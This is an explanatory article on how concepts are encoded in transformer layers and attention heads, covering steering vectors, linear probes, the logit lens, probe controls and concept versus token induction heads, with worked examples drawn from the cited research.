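# How the encoding of a concept in a transformer's token representations depends on layer and attention head

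## How a transformer represents one token at many layers and heads

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens and outputs, at every position, a probability for each token that might come next. It represents each position with a vector, a list of numbers, which every layer changes. Researchers look in these vectors for concepts such as fear, truthfulness or refusal, and alter the vectors to change what the model writes. For both purposes they have to choose which vectors to use, because a concept may be clearly present in some and absent from others. A full stop, for example, has different vectors at layer 3 and layer 20, and a full stop in another text has different ones again.

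### Tokens, layers and heads

Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary of words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and special symbols. How a word is split into tokens can depend on whether a space precedes it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name Ralph, which can be one token after a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. Chat models add template tokens, which are fixed markers that the chat format places around the user's and assistant's turns. A token's identity is its vocabulary item, regardless of the surrounding text. Its representation is the vector the model holds for it at a particular place in the network.

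An embedding table gives each token a starting vector, and each layer then adds to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so each token position has 97 residual-stream vectors, the starting embedding and one after each layer. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues report hints that some heads and neurons remove information this way.

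A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network of the ordinary kind). Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $a_i^{\ell,k}$ for what attention head number $k$ adds there. With $K$ heads in the layer, the update is

$$z_i = h_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_i^{\ell,k}, \qquad h_i^{\ell} = z_i + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(z_i).$$

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) uses an equation of this form and, as is usual, leaves out the normalisation steps. The equation sums over heads, whereas the textbook version stacks the results of all heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head gives a sum with exactly the same value. Each head therefore makes its own additive contribution, which a researcher can examine or change separately.

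What a single head adds at position $i$ is

$$a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, h_j .$$

The matrix $W_V$ compresses the vector at each visible position $j$ to a much shorter one, often 64 or 128 numbers long. The head then takes a weighted average of these short vectors, with weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1, and $W_O$ expands the average back to full length. To compute the weights, the head multiplies $h_i$ by $W_Q$ and $h_j$ by $W_K$, takes the dot product of the results as a score, and applies the softmax function to the scores.

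Interpretability researchers call $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together the QK part of the head, which determines where the head attends, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ together the OV part, which determines what it writes from there. Once the weight on a source position is fixed, what the head writes from that source does not depend on the token at the destination. Elhage and colleagues found an effect of this in small models, where a head that raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also raise that of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Similarly, a head that reads a concept from one source writes the same content to every later token, and only the amount varies.

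The condition $j \le i$ in the sum is the causal mask, which lets a position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. An instruction at the start of a prompt can therefore affect the vectors of all the tokens after it, but those tokens cannot affect the instruction's vectors. The MLP computes its output at each position from the vector at that position alone, so it moves no information between positions.

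Normalisation also works on one position at a time. In the usual arrangement, described by Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, one normalisation step comes before attention and another before the MLP. They count eight points inside each layer where a researcher could read off a vector, so "the representation at layer 12" does not fully specify which vector is meant. They found that the best place to read depends jointly on the layer and the point within it.

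### Why token identity fixes only the starting vector

The embedding table's only input is the token's identity, so two full stops in unrelated texts get the same row. Models encode word order in different ways. The most common method, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), is rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in the query and key vectors (the products of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ above) by angles that depend on position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are. This method adds nothing to the embedding itself, and *Translution* (2025) writes the input to the first layer as the token's own vector, with no position term.

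In a model with rotary encoding, a token's vector before the first attention layer does not depend on the tokens that precede it. The two full stops therefore start with identical vectors, which remain identical after the first normalisation step. They can first differ when the heads of layer 1 form their weighted averages, because the two texts provide different earlier tokens to average over. If the heads happened to add the same thing in both texts, the MLP would also receive identical inputs and return identical outputs, and the vectors would still be equal when they entered layer 2. The same argument applies at every layer. Attention heads therefore introduce every difference between the two full stops, which the MLPs can then enlarge, rotate or cancel.

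In older designs, a token's starting vector also depends on its position. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) gives a general formula in which the starting vector is the token embedding plus a position embedding. Under that scheme, putting a twelve-token instruction in front of a prompt moves every later token twelve places along and so changes its starting vector. This change depends only on the instruction's length, so any other twelve tokens would have the same effect.

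Elhage and colleagues analyze a transformer with its layers removed, which embeds a token and converts the vector straight into predictions. Such a model can learn only which tokens tend to follow which (for example, "Obama" after "Barack"), because nothing carries information from one position to another.

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) also provide experimental support. They built matched pairs of short texts, one expressing ambition and the other not, and trained probes (simple classifiers that read a concept from a vector) on the final token's vector in Llama-3-8B. Accuracy was close to 50%, or chance, at the embedding stage and 81% after one layer. A probe on the average of all the tokens' starting vectors reached 87% before any layer had run. This is consistent with the argument, because a text about ambition contains different words from its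 partner, and the average keeps some trace of them while the final token's starting vector does not. In short texts, then, a good probe score can largely reflect the choice of words.

In one experiment on toxic comments, *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (2025) averaged the static embedding of an instruction with that of each comment, bypassing the model's layers. The choice of instruction then made no significant difference to how well a probe could classify the comments. A given instruction shifts every comment's vector by the same amount, so comments that were hard to separate stay hard to separate. An instruction's effect can vary with the text only if the instruction goes through the layers.

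### Concept directions and steering

The word "concept" is used loosely, but Abdelwahab and colleagues define a concept as an entity with a set of features that determine what belongs to it. In practice, researchers turn the definition into a rule for labelling texts, and the labelled texts largely determine what they study. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point to two well-known studies of "gender" inside language models, one on word pairs such as king and queen and the other on gender bias in sentences about nurses. Although both studies use the word "gender", a direction found in the first may be unrelated to what the second studied.

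Given a set $D^+$ of texts with the concept and a set $D^-$ of texts without it, the simplest way to look for the concept at some place in the network is to average and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x).$$

This is the mean-difference vector. Computing $h(x)$ requires choosing a layer, a token position, and either the residual stream or the output of one head. Torop and colleagues use the output of one head at the last token, so every head in the model has its own $v$. Davarmanesh and colleagues use the residual stream after each layer. They construct their prompts in the usual way. Half the prompts start with a prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", the other half lack it, and all of them ask for thoughts on a bland statement about life or money. Every prompt ends with the same template tokens.

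A concept direction is any vector along which representations with and without the concept differ, and the mean difference is one estimate of it. Fitting a regression gives another. To measure how strongly a representation $h$ shows the concept, one takes the dot product $h \cdot v$, the formula that students get in Northeastern's *Week 2*, a university course page on steering. To steer, one adds the vector while the model runs:

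$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha v .$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. A positive value is meant to promote the concept and a negative one to suppress it, though Torop and colleagues note that a value too large in either direction makes the model's text incoherent. At the site of the addition, the new score is $h \cdot v + \alpha |v|^2$, which always exceeds the old one when $\alpha$ is positive. No formula at that site can determine how the changed vector affects the rest of the network.

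All this rests on the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a hidden state that encodes the concepts $C_1, \dots, C_n$ as the sum of one vector $c_i$ per concept, $h = c_1 + \dots + c_n$. If this held exactly, adding a concept would mean adding its vector, which would leave the rest of $h$ unchanged. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates a stricter definition, in which moving along a concept's direction makes the corresponding attribute more likely without affecting causally unrelated attributes.

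The claim that models represent all features as directions is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weaker claim that some features are directions has plenty of support, but it is nearly impossible to refute because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. Whether a linear probe finds a feature can also depend on how the feature is described. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black discs from white with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the discs were labeled "mine" and "yours".

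Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind can be tested only if it specifies the model, the location inside it, the feature and the data. That seems right, and it poses a problem for work on middle layers, because the main theoretical results supporting linear structure apply only to the final layer, just before the model converts its vector into predictions. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in earlier layers. The survey treats this mismatch as an open problem.

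The word "direction" is also ambiguous, because the vector that best reads a concept and the vector that adds it are in general different. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows this by working out how each vector transforms when the coordinates change. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates the difference with two concepts, cat and happy. Suppose the model adds (1, 0) for cat and (1, 1) for happy. To read cat without interference from happy, a probe needs the vector (1, −1), whose dot product with (1, 1) is zero. But (1, −1) equals twice the cat vector minus the happy vector, so steering with the probe would produce more cat and less happy.

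### A worked example

In a simplified example, two prompts end in the same template token, but only one has a concept prefix. Vectors have two coordinates, and by the argument above, the last token starts as the same vector in both prompts, say, (1, 0).

Layer 1 has two heads. At the last token, head A puts weight 0.8 on a prefix token, from which its OV part writes (0, 1), and the remaining 0.2 on positions from which it writes nothing. It therefore adds 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.8), and the last token's vector becomes (1, 0.8). The other prompt has no prefix. Attention weights must still sum to 1, so all the weight goes to positions from which head A writes nothing, and the vector stays (1, 0).

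Head B puts no weight on the prefix. It attends to the statement that both prompts share and writes, say, (0.3, 0) in each.

| Place, at the last token | With prefix | Without prefix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Output of head A | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.8) |
| Output of head B | (0.3, 0) | (0.3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Residual stream after attention | (1.3, 0.8) | (1.3, 0) | (0, 0.8) |

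If every pair of prompts behaved like this one, the mean-difference vector would be zero before attention and (0, 0.8) after it. Among the heads it would exist in A only. A researcher who looked for the concept in head B would find nothing, although B is active and belongs to the same layer and the same token. (Real heads are messier. Softmax never gives a visible position a weight of exactly zero, so head B would show a faint difference.)

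Suppose the full stop at the end of the statement also received some information from the prefix in layer 1, so that its second coordinate is now 0.5 in the first prompt and 0 in the second. A head in layer 2 that puts weight 0.6 on this full stop and copies the second coordinate adds (0, 0.3) to the last token in the first prompt and nothing in the second, so the difference between the two last tokens grows to (0, 1.1). This head also puts no weight on the prefix, but it carries the concept because an earlier head already moved it to a token that both prompts share. This can happen in any layer from the second onward.

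Steering imitates the prefix only locally. Adding $v$ = (0, 0.8) with $\alpha = 1$ after the attention step of layer 1, at the last token of the prompt without the prefix, turns (1.3, 0) into (1.3, 0.8), the vector that the prefix would have produced there. But the full stop's second coordinate is still 0, so the layer 2 head has nothing to copy, and the steered run and the run with the prefix differ again in layer 2.

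### Readable, used and steerable

Three questions about a concept at a given place in a transformer are easy to confuse: whether the concept can be read there, whether the transformer uses it there, and whether one can steer the output from there. Even the toy model shows that these questions have separate answers.

Suppose everything after layer 1 reduces to the dot product of the last token's vector with some fixed $u$, and a higher score means more of the concept in the output. If $u$ = (0, 1), the answer to all three questions is yes. The prompts score 0.8 and 0, and adding $v$ to the second raises its score to 0.8. If $u$ = (1, 0), a probe still separates the two prompts perfectly, since their vectors haven't changed. But both prompts now score 1.3, and adding any multiple of $v$ leaves that score unchanged. The concept is readable, but it doesn't affect the output, whether it comes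 from the prompt or from adding $v$. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns of this case, in which a variable is present in a model's activations but has no causal connection to its outputs.

Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between how a model forms a representation and whether it uses it. A probe gives evidence about the first, but testing the second requires intervening on the model, for instance by activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value from another run.

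Steering also interferes with the model, but it doesn't fully settle whether the model uses the concept. In the example with $u$ = (0, 1), adding (0, 0.8) to the output of head B has the same effect on the model's output as adding it to head A, because the residual stream is a sum and does not separate the heads' contributions. (In a real model, head B could only supply this vector if its $W_O$ can write in that direction.) Steering therefore works from head B, even though the concept is not readable there and the model's own computation never put it there. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that a vector that reliably shifts a model toward refusal or politeness lets an experimenter influence its behaviour, but does not show that the model itself relies on that variable. The vector may mix several concepts, and it may not be the only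 one that works.

Something close to the head B case occurs in real models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes tasks that could be induced by adding a vector, even though the logit lens could not decode them at a middle layer. The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix to that layer. The finding covers only this readout, and a trained probe might still decode the task.

With $u$ = (1, −1), the prompt with the prefix scores 0.5 and the prompt without it scores 1.3, so adding the concept's mean-difference vector pushes the output away from the concept. Although this example is contrived, Torop and colleagues found heads that behave this way in all three models they tested. The mean-difference vectors of these heads separate texts with the concept from texts without it very well, but adding them makes the model express the concept less.

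## What probes find at each layer, head and token

To find out whether a concept is readable at some place in a transformer, researchers usually train a linear probe there. They run labelled texts through the model and save one vector $h$ from each, always from the same layer and token position. They then fit a classifier

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

in which $\sigma$ turns the score $w \cdot h + b$ into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for texts with the concept and close to 0 for the rest, while the transformer's own weights stay fixed. A concept with more than two values needs one row of weights per value and a softmax in place of $\sigma$. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses this version to sort sentences by the "Big Five" personality traits, with a separate classifier at each layer that reads the final token.

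Accuracy is the share of held-out texts whose scores fall on the correct side of a threshold. AUC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Suppose the texts with the concept score 3, 2 and 0.5, and those without it score 1, −1 and −2. With the threshold at 0, five of the six are on the correct side, so the accuracy is 83%. The text with the concept scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one text from each group, so the AUC is 0.89. Adding 5 to every score would lower the accuracy to 50%, because every text would now count as having the concept, but the AUC would stay the same. When researchers apply a probe to a new topic, a shift common to all the new vectors can likewise make the threshold wrong without changing the ranking.

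Training a probe at every layer gives a curve of accuracy across layers, and training one at every layer and token position gives a grid. To compare heads, researchers train each probe on the vector that a single head adds to the residual stream, instead of on the residual stream itself. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so this takes 1,024 probes per token position, and some will score well by luck. Anyone who chooses heads by probe accuracy, as some steering methods do, should test the chosen heads again on new texts.

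Summaries of a layer curve can mislead too. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) probes the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at each layer, and reports both the peak layer and a "center of mass", the average layer number weighted by accuracy. The center of mass barely moves, because layers with chance-level accuracy still add weight. For a yes-or-no concept in a 32-layer model, with layers numbered from 0, a jump from 50% to 90% accuracy halfway up gives a center of mass of 17.8, compared with 15.5 for a flat curve.

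### The logit lens

A probe detects only the concept in its labels. The logit lens needs no labels and gives its answer in words. It takes the vector after layer $\ell$, skips all the remaining layers, and applies the final normalisation and the output matrix $W_U$ directly:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h^{\ell})).$$

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, a 2023 blog post, applies this method to the last token of "The capital of Germany is". Words for "city" in other languages appear by layer 11, and relevant English words by layer 14. "Berlin" appears at layer 19, and its probability rises from under 1% to 96% between layers 20 and 24. It then falls slightly as continuations such as "the" and "home" become more likely. A probe for prompts about Germany could succeed at all these layers without revealing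 these changes.

The same post also decodes what attention alone adds. At layer 24, the attention output consistently decodes to words related to countries, even for prompts unrelated to countries. For "Pineapples are a delicious fruit", the decoded output mentions Hawaii, though the model's continuation is about cooking and desserts.

A middle layer often stores a concept along a different direction from the one the concept will have at the output, but the method assumes the two are the same. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) lists the known problems: the readouts are biased toward certain tokens, they are unreliable in early layers, and the lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. An uninterpretable readout is therefore poor evidence that a concept is absent.

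*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how much the lens can miss. On five families of tasks, the lens's accuracy was zero in layers 0 to 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. For one family, sequences, a small trained MLP decoded the answer at layer 5 with an accuracy of 0.91, while the lens reached only 0.60 at layer 20. For word transformations and analogies, the lens decoded the answer at an earlier layer than the MLP. The paper calls the lens's accuracy "linear accessibility", which is a little misleading. A trained linear probe can learn its own direction, but the lens has to use the output's direction, so part of the gap between the lens and the MLP may have nothing to do with linearity. The lens also reflects what the model is about to output, whether or not it is correct. It found the correct answer in 47% to 95% of prompts that the model got right, and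 in 0% to 17% of those it got wrong.

Researchers have tried to repair the lens. The tuned lens trains an extra map for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction, but it tends to skip intermediate steps and jump to the final answer. The newer Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), measures instead how a small change at layer $\ell$ carries through to the final layer:

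$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The average is over a thousand prompts, all positions $t$ in them, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward. The lens multiplies $h^{\ell}$ by $J_\ell$ before the usual output step, so the logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts to five, the readout includes "halfway" and "done", which are in neither the prompt nor the output. In roughly the first third of the layers, however, the readouts are mostly noise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that all three lenses work mainly at the level of single tokens. A concept with no one-word name is easier to find with a probe.

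### How readability changes with depth

Abdelwahab and colleagues provide the most detailed layer curves for abstract concepts. They had GPT-4o write matched pairs of sentences with the same structure as sentences from old books, and removed any that named the concept or a close synonym. In one pair, the sentence with ambition begins "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and its partner begins "I need the followers to see this". The ambition set has 11,854 examples. Probes on the final token reached these accuracies:

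| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 81% | 91% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 84% | 91% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 69% | 89% | 89% |

In Llama-3-8B, accuracy starts near 50%, and three quarters of its total rise occurs at a single layer. Investigation (8,296 examples), democracy (10,270) and envy (15,350) gave similar curves in all seven models tested, so there is little sign that the four concepts are encoded at different depths.

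By contrast, the answer to a factual question becomes much more readable from one layer to the next. In Llama-3.1-8B, *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) could read the answer from the model's state for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15. Three other models had a similar one-layer jump, at layers 10, 20 and 26, and peak readability was 86% to 94%. The contrast is probably because a sentence about ambition contains words that suggest ambition, and one round of attention can bring these to the final token. The answer to a question is not in the text, so the model has to retrieve it first. Even before the jump, readability was 20% to 55%, higher than the question's spelling alone could explain, so some information about the answer is present early.

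Comparing several concepts in one model is the fairest way to test whether depth depends on the concept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) does this in Gemma-2-2B for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. For each concept, it finds the layer where the average probe score of the positive examples rises most steeply. This was layer 14 for truthfulness and layer 22 for toxicity, and sentiment also rose late. The reasoning score fell below its starting value between layers 6 and 14 before it recovered. Truthfulness also came before toxicity in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, but at quite different depths, with the steepest rise at layer 1 for truthfulness and layer 14 for toxicity.

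These raw scores are harder to interpret than accuracies. A score is a dot product, so it doubles if the vector doubles in length, even if texts with and without the concept are no easier to tell apart. Residual-stream vectors usually grow with depth, so that growth could partly explain the steepest rise in the positive examples' score.

Probe accuracy can be too close to its maximum to show differences between layers. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) probed 164 concepts in one model at many stages of its training. At the first trained stage, the median accuracy was already 99.8%, and the lowest for any concept was about 90%. With scores this high, neither accuracy nor AUC could be used to rank the concepts, the 24 layers or the 61 stages. When accuracy varies this little across layers, the "best layer" may well be noise.

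### Concepts at tokens that do not name them

Attention copies information forward, so a concept can become readable at a token whose identity is unrelated to it. Grammatical number is a simple example. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied it in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions ("features") from a large learned dictionary. To find features that separate singular from plural, they kept those with a Cliff's delta (twice the AUC minus 1) above 0.7 or below −0.7, which corresponds to an AUC above 0.85 or below 0.15.

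Grammatical number can be read at the noun before any layer has run, since "bird" and "birds" are different tokens. By the fifth layer, it can also be read at later tokens. In sentences such as "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for", a feature associated with plural verbs was higher at every token after the noun when the subject was plural, including tokens like "he" and "out". These copies can interfere with verb agreement. After a phrase like "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular to agree with "mother", and removing the feature from the last token made a singular verb more likely.

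*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) found that models gather information about sentiment at commas, full stops and nouns as well as at emotional words. In GPT-2 small, given prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", certain heads write sentiment to the second "movie", and later heads read it from there. On real film reviews, erasing the sentiment direction everywhere removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy, and erasing it only at commas removed 36%. So the model uses the sentiment information at commas, which a probe alone could not have shown.

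In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a representation of truth at the full stop that ends a statement. At layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B, the vectors at that token clearly separated true statements from false ones. The vector at the last word was less useful because it sometimes mainly reflected the word itself. For example, statements that ended in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true.

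*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a paper on small models, explains why the full stop makes such a difference. If a true statement and a false one differ only in their last word, the difference between their vectors at that word mixes truth with the identity of the two words. If both statements end in a full stop and the probe reads that token, the vectors can differ only because of what attention has brought there. The paper warns that a one-dimensional "truth signal" found at the last word in every model actually reflects the word's identity.

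The exact punctuation mark at the end of a prompt seems to have little effect on the truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) replaced the final colon with a full stop in prompts that ask whether a statement is correct, and the truth directions stayed close to each other, especially in later layers. Removing the closing word "Answer" changed the direction more, bringing it close to the one found with no instruction. In a one-layer toy model from *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), any token that attends to both halves of a statement receives the same truth-related quantity, which may explain why the exact mark matters little. The full stop is useful mainly because it comes after both halves and has no relevant meaning of its own.

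The information encoded in a full stop's vector also changes with depth. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, collected sets of a thousand Wikipedia passages, all ending in a full stop, and ran them through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The deeper the layer, the more closely the distance between two full stops' vectors matched the difference between the model's next-token predictions. A probe on a full stop's vector in a late layer may therefore detect what the model is about to write as much as what the text contains.

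Averaging over all tokens, as many studies do, hides these differences. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that in short texts, probes on the average did better than probes on the final token at most layers. They then wrote 50 stories of 32 sentences each, in which only two sentences expressed ambition. At layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, the output of the final-token probe, averaged over the stories, rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell afterwards. A probe on the running average did not show this pattern, because the other sentences diluted the signal.

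### What the controls rule out

A high score can come from the probe instead of the model. The more flexible the probe, the more of the task it can learn by itself. The MLP that found sequences at layer 5 may be an example: if the vector holds the last number in a series, a nonlinear probe could learn to work out the next one. The direct remedy is to use a smaller probe. Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed the vectors until the probe had 40 parameters instead of 4,096, and accuracy in Llama-3-8B stayed at 75% or more. At layer 1 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a probe with 80 parameters scored higher (74%) than one with all 896 (69%), so gaps of a few points between layers may not mean much.

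Random labels are the most common control, but they come in two versions that test different things. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels and tested them on the true ones, and accuracy fell to about 50%. Almost any classifier, however flexible, would do the same, because shuffled labels contain no information about the true ones. The result rules out little more than a scoring mistake or an unbalanced test set, either of which could give high accuracy to a probe that has learned nothing. The second version tests whether a probe can learn a task by itself. Researchers invent an arbitrary rule, such as a random label for every word in the vocabulary, train the probe on it, and test it on the same rule in new texts. If the probe does well on that too, its success on the real concept is weaker evidence that the representations encode it.

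Probing an untrained copy of the model helps to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the wording of the input. The copy has random weights, but its vectors still carry traces of the input words. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, probes on the untrained model's residual stream had a median accuracy of 65%, against 50% with shuffled labels, so 15 points of accuracy required no learning by the model. *The Shape of Wisdom* does a similar check by replacing the model's state with a vector built from the question's spelling.

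None of this helps if another feature correlates with the concept in the data. True statements tend to be more probable than false ones, so a probe for truth may really detect probable text. Marks and Tegmark tested this with statements that contain "not". After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, so the most likely statement is false. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on such data, while probes trained on comparisons of numbers had over 95% accuracy on Spanish vocabulary in the two larger models. Success on a held-out domain rules out a correlated feature that tracks the concept only in the training domain, but not one that tracks it in both. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from "commonly believed".

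The stand-in can also change with depth. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, statements about cities and their negations separate in opposite directions, so a probe trained on the plain statements would label the negated ones backwards. One explanation Marks and Tegmark offer is that these layers represent how closely two things are associated, and "Paris" and "France" are closely associated with or without a "not". The two directions line up only in later layers. Abdelwahab and colleagues tested their probes on sentences from the same generator as the training data, so they did not check whether the accuracy they found in early layers holds for other kinds of sentences.

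Random directions serve as a control for experiments that change the vectors. Tigges and colleagues swapped the value along a single direction between positive and negative reviews. The best learned direction flipped the output in 53.5% of cases and a random one in 0.6%, so the choice of direction matters. Solinsky and Pakhomov tested features for the query vectors of one attention head. Removing a single feature reduced the head's transfer of number information by more than half for 11.0% of the features, but removing a random vector did the same in 11.6% of cases, so they gave up on those features.

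Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is present. Palit and colleagues removed the features that contributed to their toxicity probe but not to the next token. This lowered the average toxicity score from 103 to 41 and did not change the predicted token in any prompt. For truthfulness, the score fell from 42 to 30 and the token changed in a quarter of the prompts. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed it in every prompt and left both scores almost unchanged. The test covers only one token, though, and a representation of toxicity that does not affect the next word might still affect a refusal several words later.

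## Heads that carry meaning and heads that carry wording

A model's vector for the word "boat" has to hold both the word's meaning, a vehicle that floats, and facts about the word itself, such as that it is a lowercase English noun that starts with b and rhymes with "coat". The model uses the meaning to translate the word and the spelling to find a rhyme. An attention head copies only what its own OV matrices select from the vector it attends to, so two heads that attend to the same token can write quite different information. In several models, some heads mostly copy a word's meaning and others mostly copy its exact tokens.

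### Token erasure

Single tokens often have no meaning of their own. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", so it has to build the word's meaning from pieces that don't contain it. Because of the causal mask, only the last piece and the tokens after it can attend to all four. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, looked for traces of this process in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At every layer, they trained linear probes to predict the current token, the next token and each of the three previous tokens from a single vector.

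At most token positions, the probes became gradually less accurate at identifying the current and previous tokens in deeper layers. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", or of a multi-token word in a Wikipedia article, their accuracy collapsed within the early layers. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure, and suggest that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole word. Accuracy did not collapse at the first and middle tokens of the names, which it should have done if the problem were that the probes had seen too few names in training.

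"Erasure" may be too strong a word, because a linear probe can also fail when the information has moved to directions the probe did not learn. The effect is also an unreliable guide to what the model treats as a word. Feucht and colleagues used a score based on it to split 500 Wikipedia articles into units. With Llama-2-7b, this produced about 1,800 multi-token sequences, of which 45% were words or names. It missed nearly all the other words and names in the articles. With Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were words or names.

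### Token and concept induction heads

Induction heads copy text that has already appeared in the context. If a passage contains "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing", and "w" appears again later, an induction head at the second "w" attends to the earlier "ax" and raises the probability that "ax" comes next. This copying works one token at a time, so it cannot explain how a model translates "pommes de terre" as "potatoes", where even the number of tokens changes. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads, which they call concept induction heads, that copy whole words.

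To find them, they built prompts with two halves. The first half is a run of random tokens followed by a name with tokens $c_1, c_2, \dots$, and the second half repeats the random tokens and then $c_1$. In a corrupted version of the prompt, other random tokens replace the whole first half, so the model has nothing to copy. They ran the model on the corrupted prompt but inserted one head's output from the original run, at the last random token, just before $c_1$ (a case of activation patching). The head's concept-copying score is the average effect on the probability of $c_2$ over a set $C$ of 1,024 names:

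$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big[P(c_2 \mid \text{head patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{not patched})\Big].$$

The test uses $c_2$ because a head that copies one token at a time would raise the probability of $c_1$, the next token. A head that raises the probability of $c_2$, the token after that, is probably carrying the whole name. The token-copying score measures the effect on $r_1$ when the name is replaced with random tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$. Some heads might copy several arbitrary tokens at once, so Feucht and colleagues also measured the effect on $r_2$. In all four models they tested, the largest effect on $r_2$ was at most a third of the largest effect for names.

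Single heads have tiny effects. The top concept-copying head in Llama-2-7b, head 1 of layer 14, scores 0.0011, about a tenth of a percentage point, which is roughly ten times the score of the next-highest head. A ranking based on such small numbers needs support from other evidence.

Concept-copying and token-copying heads differ partly in where they attend. The next-token matching score is a head's average attention from the last repeated random token to the token that should come next. The last-token matching score is its attention to the last token of the concept's name. Both scores weight attention by the length of the value vector, so attention to tokens the head copies little from counts for less. When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token-copying heads attend to "window" and concept-copying heads attend to "ane". Across all the heads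 in the model, token copying correlates with next-token matching at r = 0.63, and concept copying with last-token matching at r = 0.44. Attention to the ends of names therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in concept copying.

### What each set of heads does for the output

The strongest evidence comes from removing the heads. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list that the model had to complete with translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. They then replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with their averages over unrelated text, and measured accuracy on 1,024 prompts per task. In Llama-2-7b the results were:

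| Task | Token-copying heads removed | Concept-copying heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Unaffected | Accuracy drops |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Copying English words survives both ablations because the model can do it either way, by repeating the tokens or by repeating the meaning.

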